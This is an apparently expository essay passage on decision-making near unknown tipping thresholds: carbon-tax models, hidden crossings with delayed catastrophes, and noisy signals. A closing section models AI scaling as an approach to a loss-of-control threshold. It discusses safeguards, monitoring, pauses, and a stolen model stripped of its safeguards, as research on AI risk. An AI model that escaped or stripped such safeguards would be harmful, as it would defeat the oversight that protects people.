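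An even larger part of the tax increase is hidden in c₀. A tonne emitted now stays in the air and keeps warming the planet, so it also raises the chance of crossing the threshold in later years, and V₀ already includes that danger. In *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature*, Wiskich (2019) says that only a small part of Lemoine and Traeger's tax increase comes from the policymaker's influence on the hazard. But *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, a conference draft by Lemoine and Traeger (2014), says that tipping points raise the tax mainly because a higher tax makes future tipping less likely. Both descriptions could be right if Wiskich was counting only the hazard in the current year.

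The differential welfare impact can also encourage risk-taking. Lemoine and Traeger give the example of a heavily indebted country that may lose the confidence of its lenders. More borrowing makes that crisis more likely, which is a reason to borrow less. But if the country expects its lenders to forgive part of the debt in a crisis, an extra euro of debt costs it less after the crisis than before, so it has less reason to limit its borrowing.

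### Tax and temperature

In the 2012 working paper, the optimal tax for 2015 is close to $10 per tonne of CO2 without tipping points, $13.5 with the strongest feedback tipping point, and $14 with the strongest carbon sink tipping point. The effect on warming takes longer to appear. The table shows the paper's figures for the best policy if the climate never tips, and the chance under the uniform prior that the threshold lies below the peak temperature.

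| Tipping point that the policymaker allows for | Peak warming | Peak CO2 (parts per million) | Chance that the threshold lies below the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3°C | 637 | 73% |
| Weak carbon sink | 3.2°C | 617 | 70% |
| Strong carbon sink | 3.0°C | 588 | 64% |
| Weak feedback | 3.0°C | 592 | 64% |
| Strong feedback | 2.8°C | 560 | 58% |

Even under the most cautious policy in the table, the climate has a 58% chance of tipping, compared with 73% when the policymaker ignores a threshold that does exist. As with the aquifer, the best plan accepts a large risk, but for a different reason. The pumper had little to lose at the start, whereas the policymaker would lose only part of what they have, and much of that loss would fall in the distant future, which is heavily discounted. These results give little support to the view that the climate must not tip at all.

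In the published article, *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) report the same maximum reduction in peak warming as in the 2012 working paper, 0.5°C, and find that tipping points raise the tax more strongly over time. Their estimate of the near-term tax increase fell somewhat over successive versions. It was 50% in an early version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2011). The 2012 working paper gives "up to 45%" in its abstract and about 40% in its conclusion, which fits the rise from roughly $10 to $14. Wiskich gives the range in the 2014 article as 25 to 40%.

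### Inertia and the missing plateau

The pumper could stop the water table from sinking whenever she chose, but a climate policymaker can't stop warming at will, because the oceans take up heat slowly and the temperature lags behind the CO2 in the air. This *inertia* changes the best policy.

Lemoine and Traeger also ran a version without inertia, in which the temperature depends only on the current amount of CO2. In this version, the best policy lets the planet warm to a certain temperature and then holds it there for most of the next century. This happens because of the same kink that produces Tsur and Zemel's stopping range. At that temperature, emitting one more tonne would add the marginal hazard effect to the cost, while emitting one tonne less would only reduce the ordinary damage from warming. In DICE, cutting emissions gets cheaper every year, so eventually further cuts become worthwhile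 and the temperature starts to fall.

With inertia, the plateau disappears, and the temperature rises to its peak and then falls without a long pause. In the run without tipping points, CO2 peaks in 2163 and the temperature peaks only in 2187. CO2 is already falling by then, so the policymaker could keep the temperature constant only by increasing emissions again, which is seldom worth doing. The kink is also smaller, because a tonne emitted this year has little effect on next year's temperature. Lemoine and Traeger calibrated the two versions differently and warn against comparing their numbers directly, but the difference in shape is clear.

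Inertia also makes the safe region less useful, because the policymaker may be unable to stay in it. Lemoine and Traeger point out that delayed warming can carry the climate over the threshold even after CO2 has stopped rising. In Wiskich's model, past emissions raise the temperature during the first decade (from 2020) even if the world stops burning fossil fuels immediately, so no carbon tax can remove the risk in that decade. To stop warming at a given level, the policymaker therefore has to act before reaching that level.

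Wiskich nevertheless finds a plateau in a model that includes inertia. If the climate does not tip, the best policy in the main simulation keeps the temperature at its peak from 2110 to 2230. The carbon tax falls as a share of output before and during those years, and emissions rebound. Two differences from Lemoine and Traeger's model probably help explain the plateau. Tipping multiplies climate damages more than thirtyfold in Wiskich's model, compared with at most fourfold in theirs, so the kink is much larger. Wiskich also uses ten-year steps instead of one-year steps, which gives emissions more time to affect the temperature by the next step. Inertia weakens the case for a long plateau, but whether it removes the plateau depends on how bad tipping would be and how quickly the climate responds.

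### A wider prior and less precaution

The prior is the weakest part of the model because climate science cannot supply a probability distribution for the threshold. Lemoine and Traeger chose an upper bound of 4.27°C to put the expected threshold at 2.5°C, a value they considered consistent with the political target of limiting warming to 2°C. They then varied the upper bound from 3°C to 9°C. With a bound of 3°C, the strong tipping points raise the 2015 tax to as much as $16.5 and lower peak warming to just above 2.5°C. As the bound rises towards 9°C, the best policy approaches the policy for a world without a threshold.

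Counterintuitively, a policymaker who is less certain where the threshold lies, and so spreads the same probability over a wider range, takes fewer precautions. Widening the range lowers the risk from each step of warming. In 2005, a further 0.1°C carries a risk of 4.4% if the upper bound is 3°C but only 1.2% if it is 9°C. It also puts more of the probability on thresholds that don't affect policy. The best policy without any concern about tipping stops warming at 3.33°C, so a threshold above that temperature makes no difference. Such thresholds make up 27% of the prior when the bound is 4.27°C and 69% when it is 9°C.

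Raising the upper bound to 9°C in this test makes the policymaker less certain, but it also makes her more optimistic, because it moves the expected threshold from 2.5°C to 4.9°C. These two effects can't be separated with a uniform prior that starts at the current temperature, but they can be with an exponential prior. An exponential prior that starts at 0.73°C and has the same expected threshold of 2.5°C is considerably more spread out than the original uniform prior, since it has no upper bound. The risk of crossing the threshold in the next 0.1°C of warming is 5.5% under the exponential prior, about twice the 2.8% under the uniform prior. At 2.5°C the two priors give almost the same risk, and beyond that the exponential prior gives the lower one. Greater uncertainty about the threshold can therefore justify more caution now and less later.

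Lemoine and Traeger describe a study by Brozović and Schlenker that supports this. It examined a related problem, in which a pollution threshold varies at random and has reversible effects. Precaution first increased as the threshold became more uncertain, because pollution just below the expected threshold was more likely to cross the actual one. With still more uncertainty, precaution decreased, because much of the probability then lay on thresholds too low to avoid or too high to matter.

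The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. The initial tax fell by about half when Wiskich let the probability of tipping rise with the square of warming instead of in proportion to it, which makes a threshold just above today's temperature less likely. If the prior puts a firm upper bound on the threshold, the optimal tax in Wiskich's model goes to infinity as the climate nears that bound without tipping. Wiskich calls this an artefact of assuming that a threshold must exist below the bound. Warming without tipping cannot disprove that assumption until the climate passes the bound.

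### Aversion to ambiguity

Many people dislike a gamble more when they don't trust the odds. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*, and Lemoine and Traeger included it because the odds of tipping are guesses, unlike the odds of an unusually warm year. An ambiguity-averse policymaker does not simply average V₀ and V₁ using the chance h. She first applies a function f that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so the future is worth

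f⁻¹[(1 − h)·f(V₀) + h·f(V₁)],

where f⁻¹ converts the result back into the original units. If f is a straight line, this is the ordinary average.

Ambiguity aversion has only a modest effect in the model. Lemoine and Traeger raised their measure of aversion from 2, which is neutral, to 100, which they regard as extreme. This increased the optimal tax by 6% in 2015 and 12% in 2050 with the middle-strength feedback tipping point, and by 6% and 7% with the middle-strength carbon sink tipping point. Peak warming changed by less than 0.2°C. Their later article, *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016), likewise finds that ambiguity aversion raises the tax "only by a small amount".

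Ambiguity aversion does not always favour caution. When the chance of tipping is small, this aversion makes avoiding the loss seem more valuable, which strengthens the marginal hazard effect. When the chance is large and costly to reduce, the policymaker may prefer to keep her wealth for the world after tipping, where she will need it most. *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (KeAi, 2025) models a different reversal, in which aversion to ambiguity about the climate's sensitivity or about climate damage leads to larger emission cuts, but aversion to ambiguity about the cost of those cuts leads to smaller ones.

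Ambiguity aversion only partly addresses the problem of the wide prior. It makes a crossing count for more, but h still comes from the same uniform distribution with the same upper bound. A policymaker who suspects that 4.27°C is the wrong number cannot act on that suspicion in this model.

Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, measures the effect of not knowing the threshold more directly by comparing policies under this uncertainty with policies under complete information. The uncertainty adds between 12% and 50% to the estimated harm from a tonne of carbon, and discovering the tipping point early reduces that premium by only 9%. Titton's results and those of Lemoine and Traeger's test of the upper bound can both hold, because not knowing where the threshold is can justify a higher tax than full knowledge would, even though moving the assumed threshold further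 away justifies a lower one.

### More than one threshold

The real climate may have several tipping points, which weakens the argument that a wide prior permits less caution. In *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, Lemoine and Traeger combined three tipping points, which strengthen a feedback, weaken carbon sinks and make economic damage rise more steeply with temperature. Each has its own unknown threshold, with a uniform prior up to 7.8°C. One such threshold alone would have little effect on policy, but with three independent thresholds, the expected position of the lowest is again 2.5°C. The chance of crossing at least one of them in the first 0.1°C of warming after 2005 is 4.2%, compared with 2.8% for the single threshold in the earlier paper.

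In the conference draft, the three tipping points together raise the optimal tax for 2015 from $5.7 to $11 per tonne and lower peak warming from nearly 4°C to just below 3°C. Interactions between the tipping points have little effect on the tax in 2015, when the joint increase is only about 5% more than the sum of the three separate increases. By 2050 it is 30% more. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016), also estimates the cost of delaying the optimal policy, which in the draft is $1.9 trillion for a delay until 2050.

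The draft's tax without tipping points is much lower than the $10 in the 2012 working paper. One likely reason is that Lemoine and Traeger removed an allowance for catastrophes that Nordhaus had built into DICE's damage formula, since they were now modelling catastrophes directly. This and other changes to the model affected the dollar figures about as much as the tipping points did, so the proportional increases are probably a better guide than the dollar amounts.

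Tipping points can raise the optimal carbon tax much more in models where they cause other kinds of damage. Cai, Judd and colleagues (2015), in *Environmental tipping points significantly affect the cost-benefit assessment of climate policies*, consider a tipping point that destroys 5% of the goods that people value but do not buy or sell, such as natural habitats. If it has a 5% chance of happening each year at 4°C of warming, the optimal tax today rises by two-thirds. If it also destroys 5% of ordinary goods, the tax more than triples. Unlike in Lemoine and Traeger's model, holding the temperature constant does not remove the risk.

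de Zeeuw and van der Ploeg, in *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, confirm the importance of the marginal hazard effect but add another response. When tipping would reduce productivity, the best policy includes a carbon tax proportional to the marginal hazard and also extra saving to soften the blow. In Lemoine and Traeger's 2012 results, by contrast, the threat of tipping very slightly lowers investment.

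Lemoine and Traeger also represent tipping as a sudden switch from one set of climate rules to another. Titton (2024), in *The Dangers of Abatement Procrastination in a Tipping Climate*, instead models a process that causes tipping, in which melting ice makes the planet reflect less sunlight and warm further. The best policy in that model cuts emissions earlier than in the more common models that treat tipping as a random event.

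## Thresholds that can be crossed without anyone noticing

Suppose a planner has just raised the level, with a 50% chance of crossing the threshold. She sees no immediate effect either way. If she did cross, a catastrophe will follow at a rate of 0.5 a year, or after two years on average. If two years pass without a catastrophe, the chance that she crossed is still 27%. Of 1,000 planners in her position, 500 crossed the threshold, and the catastrophe has struck 316 of them by then. The other 184 are among the 684 survivors, none of whom can tell whether she crossed.

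In the models so far, a single moment without a catastrophe would have reduced that 27% to zero. With a *hidden crossing*, it takes five years without a catastrophe to reduce it to 8%, and ten to reduce it below 1%. The levels already visited are therefore no longer safe. Even if the planner never takes another step, she has an 11% chance of catastrophe in the third year.

Here the planner sets the level directly but the result of a step comes late, unlike with inertia, where the level itself lags behind the decision. Liski and Salanié give the example of the Greenland ice sheet. Some amount of warming would greatly speed up its melting, but nobody knows whether the world passed that point in the 1970s or has yet to reach it. Biologists have a similar idea, "extinction debt", for species already doomed by past habitat destruction.

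### The legacy of past steps

In Liski and Salanié's model (accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*), crossing the threshold triggers a catastrophe after a random delay. The delay is exponentially distributed with rate α, so the chance that a pending catastrophe arrives in the next month does not depend on how long ago the threshold was crossed. The planner cannot see or undo the crossing, but she may be able to reduce the damage by lowering the level before the catastrophe arrives.

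The *legacy* is the probability that past steps have already crossed the threshold, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. To calculate it, let x again be the highest level reached, and let T(z) be the date on which the level first passed z. There are two ways to have survived until today's date, t. Either the threshold lies above x, or it lies at some lower level z and the catastrophe has taken longer than t − T(z) to arrive. The probability of survival, as judged before the first step, is therefore

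p = 1 − F(x) + ∫ e^(−α(t − T(z)))·f(z) dz,

where the integral covers all z below x. The legacy, π, is the integral's share of the total:

π = 1 − (1 − F(x)) / p.

The timing of past steps now matters as well as their height. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, α is 0.5 per year, and three planners have each reached level 5 without a catastrophe.

| How the level rose from 0 to 5 | Legacy today |
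|---|---|
| In one step, ten years ago | 0.7% |
| Steadily, over the past ten years | 17% |
| In one step, one year ago | 38% |

If catastrophes were immediate, all three would have a legacy of zero and the same beliefs. When they are delayed, the first can be almost sure that level 5 is safe, but the third cannot.

While a planner holds the level still, her legacy falls with every quiet year. If she keeps stepping, each new step adds to it. The survival probability changes at the rate

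dp/dt = α·(1 − F(x) − p),

which is never positive and depends only on x and p. So she doesn't need the whole history to make a plan. The current level, the highest level so far and the legacy are enough.

That convenience comes from the exponential delay, which Liski and Salanié chose to keep the model tractable. If every catastrophe took exactly twenty years to arrive, the planner would learn nothing about whether a step had crossed the threshold until the twentieth year. The planner must also know the rate α. Suppose that, in the opening example, she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.02 a year. After ten quiet years, the chance that she crossed is 29% instead of 0.7%, because ten quiet years are strong evidence against a fast catastrophe but only weak evidence against a slow one. For a threshold that nobody has ever crossed, the length of the delay may be as hard to know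 as the threshold's position.

### Where to stop

To find the best stopping point, the planner weighs what another unit of level would bring her against the harm it could do. Let G(x) be the present value of raising the level by one unit and holding it there, if no catastrophe could ever happen. Let D(x) be the damage, also in present value, from a catastrophe that strikes when the level is x, and let D′(x) be the extra damage per unit of level. Since the damage arrives only after a delay, she multiplies it by

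s = α / (α + ρ),

where ρ is the discount rate. If ρ is 3%, then s is 0.94 for an average delay of two years and 0.4 for an average delay of fifty. A long delay is thus a reason to go further, as Liski and Salanié note.

If the planner knew that she had not crossed, one more unit would put the whole damage at risk, at the hazard rate. She should then stop where G(x) = s·λ(x)·D(x). If she knew that she had crossed, one more unit could not trigger anything new, but it would make the coming catastrophe slightly worse. She should then aim for the level where G(x) = s·D′(x). Call these levels the *all-clear target* and the *crossed target*; Liski and Salanié write them as QE and QD. A planner who doesn't know whether she has crossed, and who raises the level until she stops for good, should stop where

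G(x) = s·[(1 − π)·λ(x)·D(x) + π·D′(x)].

The older models are special cases of this equation. If the delay is zero, s is 1 and the legacy is always zero, which leaves Tsur and Zemel's rule for the aquifer in present values. If the legacy is fixed at 1, only the term with D′ remains, as in the exogenous models that treat the catastrophe as certain. If the delay is infinite, s is zero and the planner can ignore the threshold.

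The equation also implies that, with a hidden crossing, the kink behind Tsur and Zemel's stopping range has size s·(1 − π)·λ(x)·D(x). If the planner has probably crossed the threshold already, she has little left to trigger, so the kink is small and she has less reason to stop at the highest level reached.

Liski and Salanié recommend comparing the two targets first, because the effect of the legacy depends on which is higher. The crossed target is higher when the damage depends little on the level at which the catastrophe strikes, so retreating would save little. In that case, a planner who starts from a low level should raise it steadily and stop between the two targets. The higher the legacy when she stops, the higher her stopping point. Liski and Salanié call this attitude fatalism. If the catastrophe is probably coming and she can do little to reduce the damage, she may as well enjoy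 the benefits first.

In an epidemic example, the level is the number of infected people and the catastrophe is a breakdown of the health system. In one simulation, a planner who puts a high weight on economic output would let infections rise to 300 (in the model's units) if there were no threshold. The all-clear target is 50 and the crossed target is 110. With a legacy of 50% at the stopping point, the rule gives about 73.

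In another of their examples, the level is the world's total carbon emissions to date, and each further tonne has a constant value. If retreat saves little and the initial legacy is above a critical value, the best plan is to emit at the maximum rate for ever. Believing that it is probably too late to avoid the catastrophe can therefore justify a plan that is certain to trigger it. This conclusion follows from the strong assumptions that there is only one threshold and that going further past it brings more benefit than additional damage.

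### Retreating and coming back

When damage rises steeply with the level, the target level is lower if the threshold has been crossed than if it hasn't. If the legacy is high, it is then best to lower the level temporarily.

Suppose that each unit of level is worth 1 to the planner and adds 3 to the damage if the catastrophe strikes. The discount rate is 5% a year, α is 0.1, and she has already gone far enough that further steps are not worth the risk. If she gives up one unit for a year and then takes it back, she loses 0.05 in interest. There is a probability of about 0.1·π that the catastrophe arrives during that year, in which case she avoids a damage of 3 but never gets her unit back, for a net gain of 2. So the retreat is worthwhile when 0.2·π is more than 0.05, which means when the legacy π is above 25%.

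With a legacy of 40%, she should therefore retreat. If nothing happens, her legacy drops to 25% after about seven years, and she can return to her old level. She wouldn't retreat at 40% if she had to stay down permanently, because a permanent retreat is worthwhile only when the legacy is above 50%. A period without a catastrophe is more useful to her here than in the models with immediate catastrophes, because she can wait at the lower level to learn what her earlier steps did.

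Liski and Salanié prove that this pattern holds more generally, provided that the best path stays below both the level she would choose without a threshold and the upper end of the prior. If her highest level so far is at or above the all-clear target, she eventually returns to it and never exceeds it. If it is below the target, she eventually passes it and approaches the target. She can therefore stop advancing, retreat and later advance again, even though her preferences haven't changed and she has learned only that no catastrophe has occurred yet. The legacy affects how far she retreats and for how long, but not where she ends up.

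In the second epidemic simulation, the planner puts more weight on preventing deaths. Infections start at 230, the level she would choose if there were no threshold. With any positive legacy, her best first move is a complete lockdown. She then relaxes it gradually, and infections return to 230. The lockdown lasts longer with a legacy of 90% than with one of 50% or 10%.

Liski and Salanié suggest that differences in legacy could explain why the Nordic countries responded differently to Covid-19. Sweden adopted lenient policies, and its state epidemiologist considered the virus impossible to contain, which Liski and Salanié interpret as a belief in a high legacy. Finland and Norway imposed early restrictions, acting as if they could still prevent the worst. By late 2022, immunity and excess deaths were similar in all three countries.

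This account doesn't fit their own results very well. Where retreat saves little, a higher legacy leads to more lenient policies but should also lead to a higher final level. Where retreat saves a lot, countries should converge on the same final level, but the one with the higher legacy should have the stricter lockdown. Sweden's leniency fits the first case, but the similar outcomes fit the second. The countries may also have differed in how much they thought restrictions could achieve, which is a disagreement about D′ rather than the legacy.

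### Good news that calls for caution

Guillouet and Martimort study a planner who has no way to retreat. At each moment she chooses an action a, which earns her ζ·a − a²/2 and raises the level at the rate a. The most profitable action, if she ignores the future, is ζ. Crossing the threshold raises the rate of catastrophe from zero to Δ without any visible sign, and the catastrophe ends all income. The survival probability follows

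dp/dt = Δ·(1 − F(x) − p),

the same equation as in Liski and Salanié's model with Δ in place of α, because a constant rate of catastrophe after the crossing is just another description of an exponential delay.

But the planner's choices are different, because she can hold the level still only by setting a to zero. She then earns nothing, the same as after the catastrophe, so she never stops. If the prior has an upper end, she is certain to cross the threshold eventually and can choose only how quickly.

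In an example from Guillouet and Martimort, ζ is 2, the discount rate is 0.01, Δ is 1, and the planner knows that the threshold is at 10. Under the best plan, her future is worth about 17.6 at the start, but only 1.98 once she has crossed. She therefore approaches slowly, with an action that starts at 0.59 and falls to 0.20 just before the threshold. After she crosses, restraint has no benefit, so she immediately raises her action to 2. Guillouet and Martimort call her caution before the crossing the *irreversibility effect*.

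Now suppose that she gives a 90% chance to the threshold being at 0, so that she crossed it at the start, and a 10% chance to its being at 10. After t years without a catastrophe, the probability that she has already crossed is

0.9·e^(−t) / (0.1 + 0.9·e^(−t)).

The table follows from their formulas for the two cases.

| Years without catastrophe | Chance that she has already crossed | Her best action | Best action if she knows that the threshold is at 10 |
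|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.85 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 77% | 1.65 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.34 | 0.45 |

At first the decision-maker acts almost as if there were no future to protect. She has probably already crossed the threshold, and if she has, caution reduces her income with no benefit. Each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the threshold is still ahead and that holding back will delay the crossing, so she becomes more careful. Guillouet and Martimort call this the *pseudo-learning effect*. She never observes the threshold itself and can only infer from her survival that she may not have reached it.

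After about 4.9 years, her action falls below that of the planner who knows where the threshold is. Guillouet and Martimort attribute the steep fall to pseudo-learning, but the later gap exists only because her faster start has left her closer to the danger. By year five, she has raised the level to about 5.7, while the better-informed planner has reached only 2.8, and by year ten the two hold nearly the same beliefs. She reaches level 10 after 18.3 years instead of 24.7.

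The *end-of-support effect* is clearest when the prior is spread over a range with a firm upper end. As the level nears that end, the planner becomes almost certain that she has already crossed the threshold, so she loses her reason for restraint and her action rises towards ζ. If a crossing showed at once, she would instead lower her action, because seeing no crossing would mean that the threshold must lie in the small interval that remains. With the numbers above, her action just below the upper end would be close to 2 if crossings are hidden and about 0.2 if they are visible, even with the same level, prior and quiet record. In the 90% example, the effect raises her last action before level 10 by only about 0.000001, because by then she is almost sure that the threshold is at 10.

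The advice to speed up near the top of the range depends on the prior's upper end being correct. If the threshold could lie beyond it, she would be speeding up towards a danger she wrongly assumed she had passed. With an exponential prior, which has no upper end, her action still approaches ζ in the long run but never reaches it.

When crossings are hidden, a rule that bases the action on the level alone works only if the planner commits to staying on the planned path. Guillouet and Martimort show that such a rule can produce the best path, since each level on that path corresponds to one belief about whether the threshold has been crossed. But if the planner leaves the path, she may reach the same level sooner or later than planned, with a different chance of having crossed the threshold, and the rule then gives her the wrong action.

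In both models, believing that the threshold has probably been crossed can be a reason against restraint. In Guillouet and Martimort's model, this is partly because they assume the planner can't reduce the damage, though they mention paying to lower the level as a possible extension. In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner with the same belief should retreat sharply if the damage rises steeply with the level. People who agree that it is probably too late to prevent a catastrophe therefore still have to work out whether they can make it less severe.

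### Noisy signals and a fluctuating level

In these two models, the planner's only evidence is that the catastrophe hasn't happened, so the chance that she has crossed the threshold can only fall while she stays at or below her highest level. With measurements, it can also rise. In the opening example, the planner's chance of having crossed is 27% after two years without a catastrophe. An alarming reading that is twice as likely after a crossing as before one would raise it to 42%. A reassuring reading that is half as likely after a crossing as before one would instead lower the 27% to 16%. If she adopts strict measures whenever the chance exceeds 30%, a few ordinary readings can switch her policy on and off.

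Tankov and De Angelis, in *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, model a climate in which the remaining carbon budget before a tipping point is uncertain and noise makes it hard to detect whether the world has passed it. People in the model are reluctant to cut emissions before the tipping point but averse to the physical risks that follow it. The best policy depends on the remaining budget and the perceived chance of having crossed, and it alternates between periods of strong and weak emission cuts. A government that tightens its policy, relaxes it and tightens it again may therefore be responding sensibly to changing evidence.

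The planner in Guillouet and Martimort's model relaxes when she thinks she has crossed the threshold, whereas Tankov and De Angelis assume that people become more willing to act when they believe the world has crossed it.

Noise can also affect the level itself. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) models an owner who draws on a reserve that fluctuates randomly, for instance because of the weather. If the reserve drops to an unknown tipping point, it becomes permanently less productive. The owner sees this immediately, so there is no hidden crossing and no legacy. She only needs to track the current reserve and its lowest level so far. While the reserve is above that low, it is in no immediate danger and she learns nothing new about the tipping point.

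Unlike the pumper in Tsur and Zemel's aquifer, she can't guarantee that the reserve will stay in the safe region. A run of bad luck can push it to a new low without anyone choosing to take that step. Her best response is usually to keep a buffer, letting the reserve grow to a certain size and taking out only the excess. Décamps and colleagues show that this size never rises, and can fall, when the reserve survives a new record low, because survival rules out some of the higher tipping points. They also show that she should hold a smaller reserve than an owner who knows the tipping point is exactly at the record low, since her tipping point may well be lower.

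If the reserve is large and at its record low, she may want to extract a large amount quickly. Taking that amount in a single step can leave her with too little if the reserve tips partway, because she would have wanted to keep more of a reserve that has become less productive. She then does better to extract continuously, so that she can stop the moment it tips. The faster she does this the better, as long as she doesn't take it all in one step, so plans can get closer and closer to the highest possible value but none reaches it.

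Small steps are therefore useful here, unlike in the simplest models. They are also useful in Diekert's case, where the damage grows with the overshoot. Here they help the owner because she sees the tipping point as soon as she reaches it. If she found out years later, she would already have taken out the rest.

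## AI capability scaling as an approach to an unknown threshold

It is less obvious what to measure in AI than in an aquifer, where anyone can find the water level by lowering a tape measure down a well. Developers make their models more capable by scaling, which means training them with more computing power, more data and better methods. The fear is that at some point people will lose control of an AI system, or someone will use one to kill on a large scale. Scaling can be treated as an approach to an unknown threshold only if some quantity brings the danger closer as it rises, someone can hold that quantity constant, and holding it constant is safe.

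### What to measure

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is the easiest candidate to measure and control. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose AI systems help build their successors. In its main scenario, compute grows eightfold over 18 months while research speed grows 28-fold. An amount of compute that was harmless with last year's methods may therefore be dangerous with this year's, and a developer can keep advancing after it stops buying chips.

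Capability is closer to the source of the danger. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many standard tests into a single Capabilities Index. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that range. The measure is therefore least reliable for the models most likely to be near a threshold. Both measures also summarise performance on many tasks, so a model could gain a dangerous skill with little change in its score.

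Even with a perfect measure of capability, the estimated risk would depend on the choice of scale. Suppose that the threshold lies somewhere between a time horizon of 1 hour and one of 1,024 hours, and that models have safely reached 16 hours. If every hour in the range is equally likely to contain the threshold, the risk of crossing it by going to 32 hours is 16/1,008, or 1.6%. If every doubling is equally likely to contain it, the risk of the same step is one in six, or 17%, because six doublings remain. Both priors are uniform, and the developer has nothing comparable to the geology of an aquifer to help choose between them.

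Autonomy (how much an AI system may do without a person's approval) and the extent of deployment describe how people use AI rather than what it can do. Companies can lower both, at least in principle, by withdrawing a permission or a product. But neither covers dangers that arise while a developer is training or testing a model, and outsiders may not know that such a model exists. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a version of its model in which each firm sees its rival's capabilities only after a lag. The best single candidate for the level is probably the capability of the strongest model in existence, released or not, even though nobody can measure it well.

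### Jumps between models

Someone pumping groundwater can lower the water table by a centimetre, but an AI developer gets a new model all at once and can't be sure beforehand how capable it will be. If the threshold is fixed, a jump is no riskier than small steps over the same distance, but it gives the developer fewer places to stop.

In the toy model with a uniform prior on the threshold from 0 to 10, where income equals the level, the best stopping level is 5. A developer at 4 whose next model would land at 7 should stay at 4, because a 50% chance of surviving the jump would lower her expected income to 3.5. A developer at 3 whose next model would land at 6 should go ahead, because her expected income would rise to 3.43, even though 6 is above the level she would have chosen.

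Progress may also speed up as AI systems take over more of the research. In Gan's scenario, capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last 3 of the 18 months, which account for three-quarters of the total hazard. A developer who judged the danger by the first year would have faced very little of it by then.

### Safeguards that move the threshold

Geology fixes the depth at which salt enters an aquifer, but people can change how much AI capability is safe. They can train models to behave better, monitor them, or strengthen society's defences against misuse. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at a constant rate whatever AI firms do, and everyone knows where it is. There is no risk while the most capable AI is at or below the threshold. Once its capability exceeds the threshold, disaster can strike at any time, at a rate that can grow with the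 gap between them. If firms pause when capability is one unit above a threshold that rises by half a unit a year, they remain in danger for two years.

A single number is still enough in that model, because the risk depends only on the gap between capability and safety. The same approach would work for an unknown threshold if safeguards could be measured on the same scale as capability. Suppose the level is capability minus safeguards, the threshold has a uniform prior from 0 to 10, and a level of 5 has proved safe. If capability rises from 5 to 8 while safeguards rise from 0 to 3, the level is still 5 and the new AI model adds no risk. But if someone steals it and removes the safeguards, the level jumps to 8, with a 60% chance of crossing the threshold, even after years of safe use with the safeguards in place.

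Gan represents safeguards as knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later model by the same proportion. The monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S),

where F is capability, Ḟ is the speed at which it rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in operation, and k(F) is the danger of each further unit of capability. Only the part with k behaves like an unknown threshold. A pause removes that part while it lasts and gives S time to grow, but the developer still bears the danger of the models already running.

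In the scenario, the final model without any protection would have a catastrophe hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the regulator's limit. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. Even if the developer devotes all its compute to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes at least 17.2 months in total. The regulator allows 30 months for the whole development because a rival would catch up if it took longer. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the hazard limit and the deadline.

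Gan takes the scenario's risk figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The numbers are therefore not evidence that a pause of a given length would work. But the model includes a reason for pausing that the aquifer case lacks, which is that waiting can make the next step safer.

### Whether standing still is safe

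In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether faster technological progress makes human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss, more likely. Their answer depends on whether the danger comes from being at a given level of technology or from moving to a new one.

They call the danger of being at a level *state risk*. If the yearly hazard at technology level A is δ(A), and Ȧ is the speed of progress, the total hazard over the whole path is

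∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA.

Faster progress means less time at each level of technology, which lowers the total hazard unless that total is infinite anyway. Staying at the present level forever would eventually be fatal. In one example, the present hazard is 0.1% a year, so if technology stopped advancing, the chance of surviving another 1,000 years would be 37% and would keep falling towards zero. In the same example, a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of long-term survival, which is otherwise 65%, by about 0.7 percentage points.

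*Transition risk* is the danger of moving to a new level. Its yearly hazard is proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress, and the total hazard contains the factor Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, the total doesn't depend on speed, and only stopping reduces it. An unknown fixed threshold is an example of this case, because its yearly risk is λ(x) multiplied by the speed of advance.

Two people who are equally worried about AI can therefore reach opposite conclusions. One has a reason to hurry if she thinks current AI is dangerous to live with and later technology will be safer, while the other has a reason to stop if he thinks the danger will come from the next model.

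The case for hurrying also requires safety measures to speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that this may happen, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. But they give a counterexample in which the hazard is A/(1 + t)² and the divisor represents safety measures that improve independently of A. If A grows like (1 + t)^0.5, civilisation has some chance of surviving forever. If A instead grows like (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain. An AI industry whose capabilities grow faster than its safety research looks more like this counterexample than like the balanced acceleration in their main argument.

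AI probably poses both kinds of risk. Criminals can misuse a model for as long as it is available, which is a state risk, and a newly trained model may behave in ways nobody has seen before. Gan assumes that the hazard at full speed is split equally between the two. The larger the share of state risk, the less the idea of a safe region applies to AI.

### Evidence from safe use

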